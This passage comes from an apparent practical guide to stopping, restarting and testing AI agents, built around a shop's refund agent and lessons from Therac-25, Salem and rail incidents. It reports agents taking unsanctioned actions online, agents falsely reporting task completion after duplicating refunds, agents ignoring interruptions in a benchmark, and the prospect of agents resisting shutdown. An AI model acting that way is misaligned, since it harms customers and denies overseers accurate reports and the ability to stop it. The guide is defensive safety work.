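| 20 seconds | Sub-agent 4 gives up waiting for an answer and sends its refund again. The gateway refuses it | "Sub-agent 4 is still running. One refund blocked." |
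| 60 seconds | Nothing more arrives | "Sub-agent 4: unknown. Two payments unknown, up to $80. An engineer has been called." |
| 4 minutes | The engineer has the hosting company switch off server 4, and the company's system reports it off | All sub-agents: confirmed ended. One payment pending, two unknown |

A display based on the stop command would have shown only "stopped" after 0.05 seconds, and the operator would have put the phone away with one sub-agent still running. The gateway would have kept that sub-agent from paying refunds, but not from deleting files on its own server or using any tool that does not pass through the gateway.

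The blocked refund attempt at 20 seconds proves that sub-agent 4 was still running at that point, which the operator could not tell before. The display returns to "unknown" by the end of the minute because the attempt does not show what the sub-agent is doing 40 seconds later. The operator can still see the attempt in the history.

After the fourth minute, the list shows 19 completed refunds worth 760 dollars, one pending refund of 40 dollars and two doubtful refunds worth 80 dollars. The blocked attempt appears next to the doubtful refund it repeated, so nobody counts the same order twice. The shop still has to settle the doubtful refunds before it restarts the agent.

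### What a second press should do

People who see no response often try again. The Camry driver pushed the power button several times, and the employee at Clapham Common made five radio calls. At Holland Park, passengers set off seven alarms in almost three minutes, the second 22 seconds after the first. Because those alarms came from different cars, they don't show how long one person will wait before pressing again. The incident does show how repeated alarms can affect the person receiving them.

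Each alarm from another car sounded at full volume in the cab, and the driver thought the first alarm was timing out and starting again. He left the cab believing that only one car had raised the alarm. A screen on the other side of the cab listed the cars, but five further alarms interrupted him while he was speaking to passengers and the controller. If he pressed the intercom button again, it cut off the car he was speaking to and connected him to the latest car to raise an alarm, without showing which car that was. RAIB thinks part of his message may have gone to a different car.

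RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design. London Underground carried one out and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*.

When an operator presses stop on the refund agent a second time, the phone should vibrate again and immediately show the latest conditions. An operator who presses again usually wants to know whether the first press worked. If the gateway has already sent a receipt, the phone can show "Stop received at 14:03" without waiting for another. It should still send the new press, in case the receipt was wrong or someone has since restarted the agent.

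If no receipt has arrived, the second press should also send the command by another route. The phone might send the first command over the internet and the second as a text message to a separate server that can close the gateway. The app should try the other route automatically after one second without a receipt, so that an operator who presses only once gets the same protection.

Any countdown should run from the first press that the gateway receives, and repeated presses must not restart it. The combined stop gives refunds in progress five seconds to finish before the operating system kills the containers. If each press restarted that wait and an operator pressed ten times, once every three seconds, the containers would keep running for 32 seconds.

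Pressing the emergency stop again should not trigger more drastic measures, such as switching off a machine that also runs a shop's website. The first press already does everything the stop is meant to do, and people press again out of fear as often as out of judgement.

The system should group all presses into one incident but record who made each one, when and from where. Ten presses from one phone probably mean that its owner saw no response. Ten employees in different departments pressing stop suggests that the fault is affecting more than refunds. The driver at Holland Park similarly needed to know how far the problem on his train extended.

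## Clearing a stop and starting again

Four minutes after the press, all four sub-agents have ended and no refunds are going out, not even the ones the shop owes. Somebody now has to decide when the agent may run again. To restart a machine, a person first resets the emergency stop, usually by twisting or pulling the button until it springs out, and then starts the machine with a different control. ISO 13850 does not allow the reset to start the machine by itself.

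Keeping the reset separate from the restart protects people whom the person at the button can't see, such as a colleague reaching into a machine to clear a jam. With an agent, the person who resets the stop may know only part of what went wrong. Suppose one clerk stops the refund agent over wrong refunds, and another presses the stop a minute later because customers are receiving each other's emails. If the reset also restarted the agent, an engineer who had fixed only the refunds would cause it to start sending emails to the wrong customers again.

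Manufacturers usually wire a machine's stop buttons in series, so if two people press different buttons, someone has to release both before the machine can run. The shop's software should likewise keep the stop in place until someone has asked each person who pressed stop what they saw, and then cleared that person's press.

### The proceed key on the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces some of these to programming errors. The control for resuming treatment made several of the overdoses worse.

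The machine had two kinds of halt. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", meant for less serious faults, the operator could press P for "proceed" to resume treatment with the same settings. The software allowed this up to five times before it forced a reset. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, AECL added the retry because the beam was regularly slightly out of tune.

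Operators therefore pressed P often. Some error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, cites a therapist who reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which did not concern patient safety. She had understood from her training that an overdose was virtually impossible.

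At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P four times, and each time the same thing happened. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200. She died of her cancer that November, but had she lived, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage.

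In March 1986, a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, paused during treatment and displayed "Malfunction 54". It showed that only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested had been delivered, so the operator immediately pressed P to resume treatment. Her patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died of complications five months later.

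The display showed a low dose because the overdose had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the beam. Operators saw low-dose faults all the time, so pressing P was a sensible response to the information on the screen.

After the Hamilton accident, the Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing P. AECL instead cut the retries from five to three. That would not have helped the patient at Tyler, where the operator pressed P once. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, also pressed it once, and his patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, made every interruption related to dose measurement suspend treatment and required operators to re-enter all the settings.

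### The restart procedure

Perez's survey of AI governance instruments found no complete account of when a stopped system may resume either, so the shop has to write its own rules. After a real fault, it could take these steps in order:

| Step | Who decides | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the logs and saved state | Nobody needs to; only the head of the investigation may later delete them | Copy them as soon as the stop takes effect |
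| 2. List completed, pending and doubtful effects | An engineer confirms that the list covers every tool the agent had | Build the list from the gateway's record |
| 3. Reconcile the list with the outside services | Finance staff settle any mismatch | Compare the records and mark the differences |
| 4. Decide what to undo | The manager responsible for refunds | Prepare proposals and carry out the approved ones |
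| 5. Correct the cause | An engineer, with a second one checking the correction | Replay the incident on a test copy |
| 6. Restore credentials | The agent's owner, who resets the stop at this point | Issue new credentials after approval |
| 7. Restart with narrower permissions | The refunds manager, who presses start | Enforce the limits and stop the agent if it exceeds them |

The shop has to save the records first because a repair can overwrite them. The Therac-25's users asked AECL for a printed record to help them diagnose faults, but the company replied that the machine did not have enough memory. The shop has to reconcile the accounts before restoring the agent's credentials, because a running agent would change the accounts during the comparison. It also has to look after anything the agent was holding in place, because a long investigation leaves time for a second accident, as at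 Lac-Mégantic.

An operator's stop can leave work half-finished, just as a failure in the agent's own code can. If the agent is left to work out what it had finished and carry on, it may do further harm. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code had failed partway through a task, after some of its changes had taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent did further harm as it continued. Adjusted for how the sample was chosen, the estimated rate is about a quarter. Twenty agents repeated an action, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. None of the 30 had repaired the damage by the end of the run. Most of these agents used older or small models, and nearly all the cases came from one simulated shopping service, so the rate for the refund agent could be quite different.

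It is therefore better to use the saved state as evidence than to resume from it. Some frameworks repeat completed actions when they resume, and the model can also make mistakes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tested six models on web tasks, found that even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions after an interruption. The shop should start a new run and give it a list of the refunds that finance staff have settled. *Serving a Revisable World* applies a similar rule to the software that runs the model, where a new run inherits only work that the server has certified as complete.

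### A refund that may have gone through

The stop left two $40 refunds in doubt, and the gateway never received an answer for either. Suppose one customer returned a kettle from a larger order and is owed the money, while the other is owed nothing.

Looking up the kettle refund at the payment service and sending it again if it isn't there can refund the customer twice. If the first request is still on its way, the clerk finds no refund and sends another. Then the first one arrives too, and the customer receives 80 dollars. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking can't rule this out unless the clerk knows the longest time a request can take, because a slow request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives.

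An idempotency key solves the problem. It is an identifier attached to a request so that the service carries the request out only once, however often it arrives. For the kettle it works like this:

1. Before sending the refund for the first time, the gateway records it with a key, "customer request 2207".
2. After the stop, a finance clerk confirms that the customer is owed 40 dollars and has the gateway send the same refund again with the same key. The clerk's authority covers this request, so the agent can remain stopped.
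3. If the first request went through, the service returns the earlier result and pays nothing more. If the first request was lost, the service pays now. If it is still on its way, the service pays for whichever copy arrives first and ignores the other.

The customer gets 40 dollars in every case, and the clerk never has to find out what happened to the first request. This works only if the service supports keys, and some services delete them after a day or so. If the investigation takes longer than that, the clerk should check the refund's status with the service before sending it again.

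Li tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes in which requests failed in various ways. When a request was still on its way, the strongest models produced a duplicate in 56 percent of episodes, despite instructions to act exactly once. Across all types of failure, making keys available for every action reduced duplicates from 28 percent to 4 percent. In 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which would not have alerted anyone to the problem.

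The shop should not leave the choice of key to the model. Li's agents usually kept the same key when they retried a request, but in a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, a model rewriting its failed code gave the same operation a new key. A restarted agent is closer to the model in that trial. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored from a saved state may rebuild a request slightly differently, so that the service treats it as new.

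The gateway could instead derive the key from the content of the request, so that two identical requests count as one. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. But it would also have matched legitimate repeats in 30 cases, such as putting a product back in a cart after the agent had emptied it. Using the number of the customer's request as the key avoids both problems, because the number stays the same however the agent words the refund, and a customer who returns a second kettle gets a new one for that request.

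The clerk should not resend the other doubtful refund, because if the first request was lost, resending it would pay someone who is owed nothing. The clerk can only check its status with the service, cancel it if possible, and wait. This doesn't have to delay the restart, as long as the gateway blocks any further refund for the same customer request.

### Undoing what the agent did

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one but can't erase it. The shop can charge a customer who agrees to return a wrong refund, or send a correction after a misleading email. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice.

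Compensating for something that never happened causes new harm. If the shop charged the second customer 40 dollars to reverse the doubtful refund, but the refund had never gone through, the customer would be out 40 dollars. So reconciliation has to come first, and each compensating action needs its own key in case somebody sends it twice.

The pending refund is the easiest of the 22 on the shop's list to deal with, if the payment service still lets the shop cancel it. The 19 completed refunds come to 760 dollars. Writing to the customers and answering their replies might cost more than the shop recovers, and some customers would resent being asked. The manager may reasonably decide to let them keep the money, but software shouldn't make that decision because it is a judgement about goodwill.

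Some effects have no useful compensation. Nobody can recover a deleted file that had no backup, take back private data that a stranger has copied, or make a customer forget an email. A broker can sell shares that an agent bought by mistake, but only at the current price. An injury caused by a robot may be permanent. In these cases people can only limit further harm, for example by changing a leaked password and warning those affected.

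Agent developers have given little attention to this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep long-term memory, found that only 27 offered any way to roll back changes. It recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If a wrong price list caused the refunds, for example, the shop could use these links to find every refund that relied on it.

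### Starting again when the cause is unclear

After the first accident at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it gave a second patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the malfunction appeared only when somebody edited the settings very quickly, as an experienced operator would.

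The hospital kept the machine out of use for more than two weeks, but it treated a failure to find the fault as evidence that there was none. The shop could easily make the same mistake, because a model may respond differently each time an engineer replays an incident.

If nobody can find the cause, the restart has to depend on limits that work whatever the cause is. AECL eventually added a circuit, independent of the software, that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. The shop could have a person approve each of the first 50 refunds, then let the gateway release three a minute for a day. If the fault returned at that rate, it would cost 120 dollars a minute instead of 1,200. Perez describes a much larger restart in stages. After Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, it trained a classifier to block the method people had used to bypass the safeguards, and access returned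 gradually until 1 July.

While the agent is stopped, customers complain and managers ask when it will be back. Paying the most urgent refunds by hand relieves some of that pressure. It also helps if the person under pressure can't clear the stop alone. Among other corrections, AECL proposed a shut-off circuit that only administrative staff could reset, so an operator with a patient waiting could not carry on without them.

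### Restarting quickly after a needless stop

If employees know that every stop leads to half a day's work, they will wait until they are surer of a fault before pressing the button. A careful reset procedure can therefore leave a faulty agent running longer.

The answer is to make recovery quick after needless stops only. After a real fault, the shop has to reconcile its refunds however the agent came to stop, so the full procedure adds little to the cost of pressing. The shop can allow a quick restart if all of the following are true:

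- The payment service's list of recent refunds matches the gateway's record, with none in doubt.
- Each of those refunds matches what the shop's order records show the customer was owed.
- Every sub-agent has ended, and none tried to act after the stop.
- The person who pressed has explained what they saw, and a colleague has found a harmless explanation for it.

Software can check the first three in about a minute. One authorised employee can then reset the stop and, as a separate step, start a new run with the usual permissions. If any check fails or can't be completed, the shop follows the full procedure.

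The quick restart is uncomfortably similar to the Therac-25's P key, but it relies on better evidence. The operators at Hamilton and Tyler had only the machine's measurement of the dose, which the overdose had distorted. The shop's checks use records that the agent can't change. If someone stops the agent again within a day for the same reason, the shop should require the full procedure even if every check passes.

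The checks will sometimes miss a real fault. If they miss one in ten, and the agent then pays out another 900 dollars before somebody stops it again, the average cost of a real fault rises by about 90 dollars. If a quick restart cuts the cost of a needless stop from 900 dollars to 50, it saves far more than that each time.

The shop should also count its quick restarts. If the same harmless behaviour keeps alarming people, an engineer should change it or explain it on the display before staff get used to clearing the stop without looking.

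## Testing the stop and showing that it meets the rules

The shop learns whether its stop button works each time someone uses it, but a well-run agent may go a year without a real stop. In that time, a developer may add a refund tool that bypasses the gateway, or a certificate that the phones rely on may expire, and the button will look the same. Customers report a broken checkout page within minutes, but a broken stop button goes unnoticed until someone presses it in an emergency.

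Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of their organisations had no tested way to shut down a running agent, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent. The company benefits from alarming results. Some of these organisations may also have a stop that works, but they don't know whether it does.

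### The shutdown that failed twice at Salem

On 25 February 1983, operators were starting up the first reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system automatically signalled a trip, which is a rapid shutdown. The signal should have opened two circuit breakers, either of which could cut the power that held the control rods above the core, but both stayed closed. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, and the rods dropped.

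When investigators reviewed the plant's records, they found that the same thing had happened on 22 February. Low water should have tripped the reactor automatically, but the breakers had not responded. An operator had tripped the reactor by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff saw a normal shutdown and restarted the plant with the fault still in it.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device was fail-safe because a steady current held it back and it released when the current stopped. The shunt trip needed a current to act. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage devices, while the manual control operated both kinds. The undervoltage devices in both breakers had been sticking, which investigators linked to poor maintenance. When these fail-safe devices failed, the shunt trips may well have saved the reactor, even though they depended on power.

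In July 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the owners of similar plants to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. The shunt trip used a different mechanism, whereas a third undervoltage device would probably have stuck for the same reason as the other two. The commission also wanted plants to test the two kinds of device separately and to review every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

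The refund agent's combined stop could hide a fault in the same way. If the gateway fails to act on the stop command but the harness works, refunds still end within seconds, and the shop would discover the broken gateway only when the harness froze. The shop's engineers therefore need to test each layer with the others switched off, and to check after every real stop which layer ended the refunds.

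### How often to test

Safety engineers call the chance that a protective device will not work when somebody needs it the probability of failure on demand. For a device that can break without anyone noticing, a common approximation is:

**average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2**

The formula divides by two because a hidden fault can appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval. Suppose the shop's stop develops 0.1 hidden faults a year, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, it is broken 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 5 percent of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 0.4 percent.

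More frequent tests also cost more. The next table assumes that each test costs 50 dollars because it interrupts refunds, that the shop has one real emergency a year, and that a broken emergency stop lets the faulty agent run for an extra hour and pay out 72,000 dollars.

| Test interval | Stop broken | Expected loss a year from a dead stop | Cost of tests a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | $3,600 | $50 | $3,650 |
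| Three months | 1.25% | $900 | $200 | $1,100 |
| One month | 0.4% | $300 | $600 | $900 |
| One week | 0.1% | $70 | $2,600 | $2,670 |

Monthly tests are the cheapest here, though the three-monthly ones come close.

The formula assumes that faults are rare and arrive at a steady rate, that every test finds every fault, and that somebody repairs the stop at once. Real tests miss some faults. Suppose a quick monthly test finds 80 percent of faults and a full yearly drill finds the rest. The faults that the quick test can find leave the stop broken about 0.3 percent of the time, and the others leave it broken 1 percent of the time, for a total of 1.3 percent. That is about three times the figure for a perfect monthly test. Running the quick test every day would only lower the total to about 1 percent, so the shop would do better to improve the test.

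Duplicate stops help less than they seem to, as Salem's two breakers showed. If the shop had two stops with unrelated faults and tested both yearly, both would be broken at once about 0.3 percent of the time. That is slightly more than 5 percent of 5 percent, because both stops are most likely to be broken just before a test. But if one fault in ten affects both stops, the figure rises to about 0.8 percent, and shared faults account for most of that.

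Software faults fit the formula poorly because software doesn't wear out. An unchanged program that passes a test once will pass the same test again. If the stop fails whenever a permission dialog is open, repeating a test with no dialog open will never reveal the problem. Most software faults come from changes to the code. Suppose the shop updates its software weekly and one update in fifty breaks the stop. With only a yearly test, the stop would be broken nearly 40 percent of the time.

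An automatic test of the stop should run on a copy of the system before every update, and block the update if the stop fails. Scheduled checks are still needed for things that decay over time, such as certificates, phone batteries, lists of telephone numbers and people's memory of where the button is.

A test can also leave the system less safe. At Three Mile Island, staff had most likely left the emergency water valves shut after a test two days before the accident. After each test, somebody other than the tester should confirm that the stop is armed again and that every layer the engineers switched off is back on.

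### An acceptance test for the refund agent

Before the agent pays its first real refund, the shop can test the whole stop on a copy connected to a pretend payment service, which accepts refunds and records the time of each one but moves no money. The agent can't change that record, so the testers can check what happened without relying on the gateway or the display.

An automatic tester then presses stop at random moments, because some faults appear only when the stop arrives within a brief window. Suppose a refund still goes out if the stop arrives in the tenth of a second between the gateway checking the refund and sending it. Each of the four sub-agents passes through that gap once every eight seconds, so a random press falls into it about 5 percent of the time. Twenty presses would miss the fault about a third of the time, while sixty would miss it about one time in twenty. Developers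 can improve the odds of catching it by adding a delay of several seconds inside the gap, so that most presses land there.

The tester should repeat the presses under each of these conditions:

| Condition | How to create it | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full load | Run all four sub-agents with 200 refunds queued and a batch scheduled for midnight | The stop waits behind other work, or the queue keeps paying out |
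| Parallel calls | Have the model request a refund and an email together, with one on a worker thread | An action takes effect after the software has reported a cancellation |
| Lost connection | Cut off the phone, then the gateway, then one sub-agent's server | The display shows a stop that never arrived, or the permission fails to expire |
| Frozen harness | Suspend the harness just before the press | Later steps wait for a confirmation that never comes |
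| Every place offered | Use each phone, page, key, chat window and physical button | One of the controls is dead |
| One layer at a time | Switch off all the others | A working layer has been covering for a broken one |

Some test runs should have no press. Munirathinam included such runs in the experiments on halt notices to confirm that an agent left alone would complete the task. Without them, testers could mistake an agent that had run out of work for one that had stopped when told to. Testers also have to move the clock past midnight after some presses, because a batch that survived the stop would not appear in the record until then.

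The shop can use a program to press the button hundreds of times, but it needs people to find out whether users misunderstand it. These people should include customer service clerks as well as the engineers who built the control. They should not know that a test is coming, because someone who expects an emergency will already be looking at the button.

The shop can tell all its staff that drills happen a few times a year without saying when. In a drill, it has the agent send obviously wrong refunds to accounts that the shop owns, so that the refunds appear on the usual screens. Starting from the first refund, the shop times how long staff take to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and reach the control. It can then use these times instead of guesses when estimating the damage from a fault.

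| Measure | How to take it | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last effect | From the press to the last refund in the payment service's record | 10 seconds in the worst run |
| Effects after the press | Count the refunds in the same record | Five, allowing for four in flight and one that leaves before the command arrives |
| Wrong-control errors | Log what each person touches first | Nobody uses a control that lets refunds continue |
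| Reading of the display | Ask each person after 10 seconds what is still running | Nobody believes that everything has stopped when it hasn't |

The worst run matters more than the average. If nineteen stops take one second each and the twentieth takes ten minutes, the average is about 31 seconds, which isn't close to any of the actual times and hides a loss of 12,000 dollars.

To test the display, the shop has to make some stops fail partly, for example by keeping the fourth server running. If every drill ends with a complete stop, an employee who always answers "it has stopped" will get full marks.

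Suppose 20 employees take part, and 17 press stop first, two press pause and one types a message to the agent. The error rate is 15 percent, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent, so the shop can't use this result to choose between two similar designs. It can still ask the three why they didn't press stop first, and moving the pause button may take only an afternoon.

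### Drills for a whole group of agents

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a "stand-down drill" for any organisation considering agents, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. The organisation orders the agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer reach its systems. The agents get no access until they pass. The organisation must test them together because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

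The article's stated aim is to be sure that agents "will obey an order to stop", but the drill itself tests more than that. An agent that obeys in twenty drills may not obey in the next one. Checking that the agent has lost its access tests a safeguard that works whether or not the agent obeys. The article also notes that a stop instruction is of little use if the agent can still use its tools.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed version for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending notice to a supplier and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. Without relying on the dashboard, somebody then checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials stopped working, the child tasks ended and the logs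 recorded it all. Tsipursky also recommends an outside evaluator, because a supplier's own system may report that everything is fine.

These are opinion pieces, and neither reports drill results. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* adds the condition that people must be able to stop the agent within the time their work allows. The article describes a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. After noticing unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting harm, so an hour was fast enough there, but the faulty refund agent would have paid out 72,000 dollars in that time.

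A drill with a cooperative agent is also little evidence that people could stop an agent that resists. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The shop can at least have testers play such an agent and use its account to try to edit the harness, create a new credential or restart the container. If the testers can do any of these things, a model using that account could too.

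The benchmark *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated work scenarios in which another model pressured the agent to continue when it shouldn't. One of the five kinds of failure it covers is responding badly when people monitor, interrupt, correct or audit the agent. Across all five, a panel of AI judges rated the agents' behaviour unsafe in 47.1 percent of cases on average. Reminding agents of the limits of their authority reduced most kinds of failure.

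That percentage covers ignored stops along with misread instructions, excessive permissions and other problems, so it doesn't show how often agents ignore a stop. The scenarios were built to provoke failure, and the standard runs lasted only four turns. A benchmark like this can help a team choose a model that is less likely to need stopping. But it tests only the model's choices, so an agent that scores very well may still run in a harness whose stop button is broken.

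### The stop clause in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build this in, assess the oversight measures in the technical documentation, and describe them in the instructions for use.

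These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

An agent that only pays refunds is probably not high-risk, so the shop may never have to comply. It would have to comply if it let the same agent decide which job applicants to interview.

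Perez notes that no public authority may use the stop that Article 14 requires. The company using a system must suspend it if it presents a risk, but the company also judges whether the risk exists. National authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled, and the European Commission can do the same with a general-purpose model. Those powers suit a product that should not be on sale, but they are of little help against an agent that is paying out 20 dollars a second.

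The legal duty can also end up with a company that cannot carry it out. A business that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or changes it substantially, takes on the supplier's duties for that system. The original firm may still run the model. It owes the new supplier information and reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act's provisions on this help are about certification and do not mention stopping.

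### Older rules for machines and trading

The EU's Machinery Regulation sets specific requirements for emergency stops. They apply from 20 January 2027 and carry over most of what an earlier directive required. The control must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Most of the other requirements, such as a stop that holds until somebody releases it, match those of ISO 13850, so following that standard is a recognised way for manufacturers to meet them.

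The regulation also requires an emergency stop to be a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. That would be a sensible rule for agents, because a company with a good stop button may feel less need for spending limits. The clause covers a robot arm that an agent controls, but not an agent that deletes files.

A closer equivalent is the "kill functionality" that EU rules on algorithmic trading have required since 2018. A trading firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange it uses, and it must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to this function or be able to reach, at any time, someone who does. Firms must also review their trading systems every year and test how they behave under stress.

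The shop could adopt these rules almost unchanged, with refunds in place of orders. The rules reflect the fact that a firm can cancel only what has not yet happened, and that it needs to know which program caused each action. Knight Capital could have used a stop function like this at 9:31, before anyone had found the cause.

### Official guidance in 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on 20 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the centre as saying that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately. The centre adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

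The advice suggests running early experiments in office hours, when more people are watching, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. For the shop, that would mean passing the acceptance test before letting the agent pay refunds at night. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the centre's earlier guidance told organisations to decide before deployment who could stop an agent.

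On 16 October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published more detailed guidance, with ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The document refers to "super intelligence" because a recent executive order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

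National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies ask developers to build ways to block, contain or end an agent's activity quickly, and to practise with drills. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. It also reports that they should have a shutdown policy that covers failed or tampered monitoring as well as agent misbehaviour, and that they should confirm the shutdown mechanisms still work before restarting agents.

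That last step would have caught the fault at Salem after the first failure. It belongs in the shop's restart procedure too, just before the refunds manager presses start.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed. Under this definition, it is not a control incident if a hidden instruction in a customer's ticket tricks the refund agent into paying out money. The distinction may help investigators, but an operator can't tell the difference while the refunds are going out, so drills should cover both control incidents and attacks.

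The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which could add some of the early, successful stops that incident databases tend to miss.

### Bills that have not become law

In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress introduced several bills on stopping AI. None had become law by early October.

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July, House | Require large AI developers to be able to stop or restrict their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to |
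| Stop Rogue AI Act | 15 September | Have NIST develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents |
| AI Emergency Button Act | 24 September, House | Keep people in control of complex AI systems, according to its sponsor |

On 16 September, the Senate blocked an attempt to quickly pass its separate AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro.

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most developed of these. According to Perez, it lists four measures: stopping a model from producing output, ending access to it, suspending one identified pattern of use, and shutting the system down. It would also require the developer to preserve the model and the data on its activity. It does not specify the order of the measures. It covers the developer's model but not the servers that run a customer's agent.

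In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A later Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, did not become law either. It would have required a companion chatbot to stop talking to a user after their second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had looked at the case.

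### Seven binding rules among forty

Of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, seven contain binding stop requirements.

| Instrument | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The person overseeing a high-risk system, and the company using it | The running system |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Heads of government agencies can require a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
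| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and suppliers after a serious incident; authorities when necessary | The running system, or its place on the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister, after finding a breach of safety duties | The service |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Regulators, if the provider refuses to correct a problem or the case is serious | The service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | The provider, on finding a major security threat; regulators if it refuses corrections | The service |
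| California's AI Transparency Act | The supplier, within 96 hours, if a licensee removes the system's ability to label its output | That licensee's use |

Only the first three affect a system while it is running. None of the forty specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts, or provides for stopping several parts at once. No law in force mentions the servers, chips or power supply that an agent runs on.

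Seven out of forty slightly understates what the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are very similar US state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. Another dozen are standards, international principles and voluntary commitments that were never meant to be binding. The survey also leaves out rules written for an activity that happens to use AI, such as the requirement that trading firms have kill functionality. Still, a company that runs an ordinary office agent will find little in any of these rules about what its stop must do.

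Company policies don't fill the gap. Perez found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in these policies to delaying a model's development or release in some circumstances, but make no commitment about stopping one that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer, as it asks developers to describe how they would withdraw a system or turn off its features, and how long that would take to reach everyone who uses it. Describing a stop is easier than building one that works, but having to state a time may prompt developers to measure it.

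Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each place where someone could halt it. Perez's incident study gives this some support. In 30 of the 35 agentic cases where a stop was possible but did not exist, the technology was missing. Most of these 30 systems were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. Perez also warns that the classification by autonomy was among the study's least reliable.

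A duty to *maintain* a stop would be better than a duty to have one, provided that regulators ask for dated test results. A supplier can easily show an inspector that a stop button exists, but to show that it works, the supplier needs a record of when people last pressed it, which software version was running, what the agent was doing and what took effect afterwards. The shop should keep the same record even if no law requires it, because it will need those details to answer customers and insurers after an accident.

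### Shutting down services that were not at fault

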